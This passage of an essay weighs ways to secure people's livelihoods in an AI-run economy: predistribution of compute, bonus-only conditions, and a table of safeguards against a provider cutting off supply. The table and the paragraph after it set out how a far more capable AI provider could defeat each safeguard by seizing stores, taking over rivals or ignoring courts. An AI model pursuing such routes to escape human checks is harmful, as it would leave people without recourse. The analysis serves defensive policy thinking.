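Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, worry that people who live on a basic income will be left "hoping the payments aren't reduced". They would rather give people the means to produce things, such as electricity, internet access, affordable devices, AI tools and the skills to use them, and do so before advanced AI arrives. Governments might treat computing power as a public utility and give every citizen and organisation a basic allocation. Someone could then run a business in a few hours a week, with AI agents doing most of the work.

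Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, call this predistribution, because it spreads income-producing resources beforehand instead of redistributing income afterwards. They draw on Rawls, who preferred a democracy with widespread ownership of property to a welfare state that leaves wealth concentrated. They cite the example of the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans.

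The GI Bill is encouraging, but it trained people at a time when employers wanted their labour. If machines do every job better, a new skill may earn very little. Huang and Manning reply that people could still own AI assets, delegate work to AI or use it for their own projects. In a dispute with the provider, the tools would matter most for letting people make their own goods, such as food, medicines and spare parts.

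It would also matter where the AI tools ran. Suppose they raise what the household in the earlier example can earn without the provider from 10 a week to 60. If the household uses them through an account with the provider, the provider can cut its earnings back to 10 by closing the account, just when it most needs the money. A model running on a computer in the town hall would keep working. The town would still need electricity and replacement parts, though, and a provider might try to control those instead.

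Local tools that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons, so they would need the same safety limits as rival AI. People could also come under pressure to rent out their allocations, which would leave large companies in control again. A ban on renting would prevent this, but somebody would have to watch how people used their computers to enforce it.

### Putting the conditions on a bonus

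Another approach keeps conditions but doesn't apply them to food and housing. *Proposal for a Form of Conditional Supplemental Income*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical world in which AI and robots do nearly all the work and everyone receives a basic income. People could earn credits on top of it by taking courses, overcoming fears, getting fit, or learning farming and survival skills. They would spend the credits on things that remain scarce, such as antiques or a holiday home in the mountains.

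This would make clause B far less harmful. The woman who skips her shifts to nurse her father would miss a holiday instead of losing her meals. Some of the activities would also make people less dependent. For example, the post recommends farming partly as protection in case the technology fails. Others are intrusive. People could earn credits for becoming less easily angered, which seems hard to check without monitoring their moods. Under the proposal, companies, governments or AIs could award the credits, so the provider of the minimum might also decide who earns them.

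The bonus could also grow until the minimum hardly mattered. One commenter agreed that a basic income should keep everyone well fed, but suggested that if poor mental health became a major threat, society might withhold "a major part of the spoils" to encourage people to look after themselves. Suppose the minimum is worth 120 a week and the bonus 30. Someone who refuses the conditions gives up a fifth of her income. If all later economic growth goes into the bonus, she may have 120 while her neighbours have 1,200. She won't starve, but they can outbid her for a home near her family. A law could prevent this by requiring the minimum to make up at least, say, two-thirds of what the provider distributes.

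A bonus for obedience would cause trouble even if nobody needed the money, as it did for the households that accepted 10 a week to stop criticising their provider.

### Comparing the safeguards

Each safeguard depends on people still having some particular power when the dispute begins.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the supply, and how fast | What people must still be able to do | How a far more capable provider could defeat it |
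|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors, at once | Persuade other donors to object | Take the machines from the donors |
| Basic income | A government, in one budget | Win elections and collect taxes | Refuse to pay tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A government, in one budget, or the companies it invests in | Win elections and outvote managers | Ignore the shareholders |
| Individually owned capital | The companies, when they next set a dividend | Enforce property rights in court | Ignore the courts |
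| Capital with switches | The companies, but at the risk of a strike | Act together and keep the switches working | Disable the switches or build machines without them |
| Several suppliers | Any one of them, for its own customers | Pay the others and make them take new customers | Take over the others, or buy up the energy they need |
| Reserves and local production | The provider, but hunger comes months later or not at all | Guard the stores and work the farms | Wait, or seize them |
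| Entrenched law with notice | The provider, lawfully only after a hearing and a delay | Enforce a judge's order | Disobey, or grow stronger during the delay |
| Tools that people own | Nobody at once, if the tools run locally | Power and repair them | Cut off electricity or parts |
| Conditions only on a bonus | The provider can quickly stop the bonus, but not lawfully the minimum | Keep the minimum large and enforce it | Ignore the limit |

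Several of these arrangements would work better together. If a court needs two weeks to rule and another supplier then needs sixty days to expand, a ninety-day store of food covers the gap with sixteen days to spare. With a court order but no store, people would go hungry while they waited for the new supplier. But the store would run out after ninety days if no other supplier had taken over.

This protects people well against a company or government that can't seize the warehouses, disable its competitors and ignore the judges all at once, but much less well against an AI that can. No arrangement in the table would stop such an AI for long if it wanted to cut people off. The safeguards would have to prevent any provider from gaining that much power, so people would need to set them up while they could still refuse to hand over control.

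### When to fix the terms

Huang and Manning argue that people should act early because they will have little bargaining power once they need support. Rich and powerful people have often rewritten tax rules in their own favour, and the owners of an AI economy might be able to avoid paying tax altogether. Governments may not be willing to introduce a large basic income until the labour market has collapsed, when the people who need it can no longer insist that it be adequate. The commitment problem is another reason to act early, since a provider that is growing stronger can't credibly promise today to be generous later.

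But people who act early may choose badly. Forethought thinks some deals about the world after AGI must be made "early, or never", and finds this frightening as well as useful. People could sign away their share of the future before they understood what it was worth, and without jobs they couldn't earn it back. *Carving up the future*, a forum post, warns that treaties and constitutions are hard to undo, and governments may write them in a hurry, with poor information and outdated moral ideas.

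AI could make the mistakes last longer. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that institutions enforced by AGI could preserve early choices for a very long time, though he isn't very confident that this will happen. His *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes how a short period of entrenched power can lead to a longer one. For example, a government given emergency control of the food supply for ten years could use that time to make its control permanent.

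Even a generous guarantee could fail if people defined it badly. Suppose a constitution gave every citizen shares in the five largest AI companies of 2027, and a sixth company later replaced them all. Everyone would still have the promised shares, but they would be worthless. Guaranteeing a fixed list of goods could also become inadequate if people later needed something nobody had thought to include.

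Alaska's founders worried about binding later governments, and their ban on earmarking left Walker free to halve the dividend. A guarantee for an automated economy could fix three rules early: nobody may reduce the supply below what people need, an independent court can enforce this, and the public can replace the provider. Later generations could still revise the amount, the source of the money and the list of goods. The provider should have no vote on those revisions, and the old minimum should continue until people agree on a new one, so that nobody can use the negotiations as a threat.
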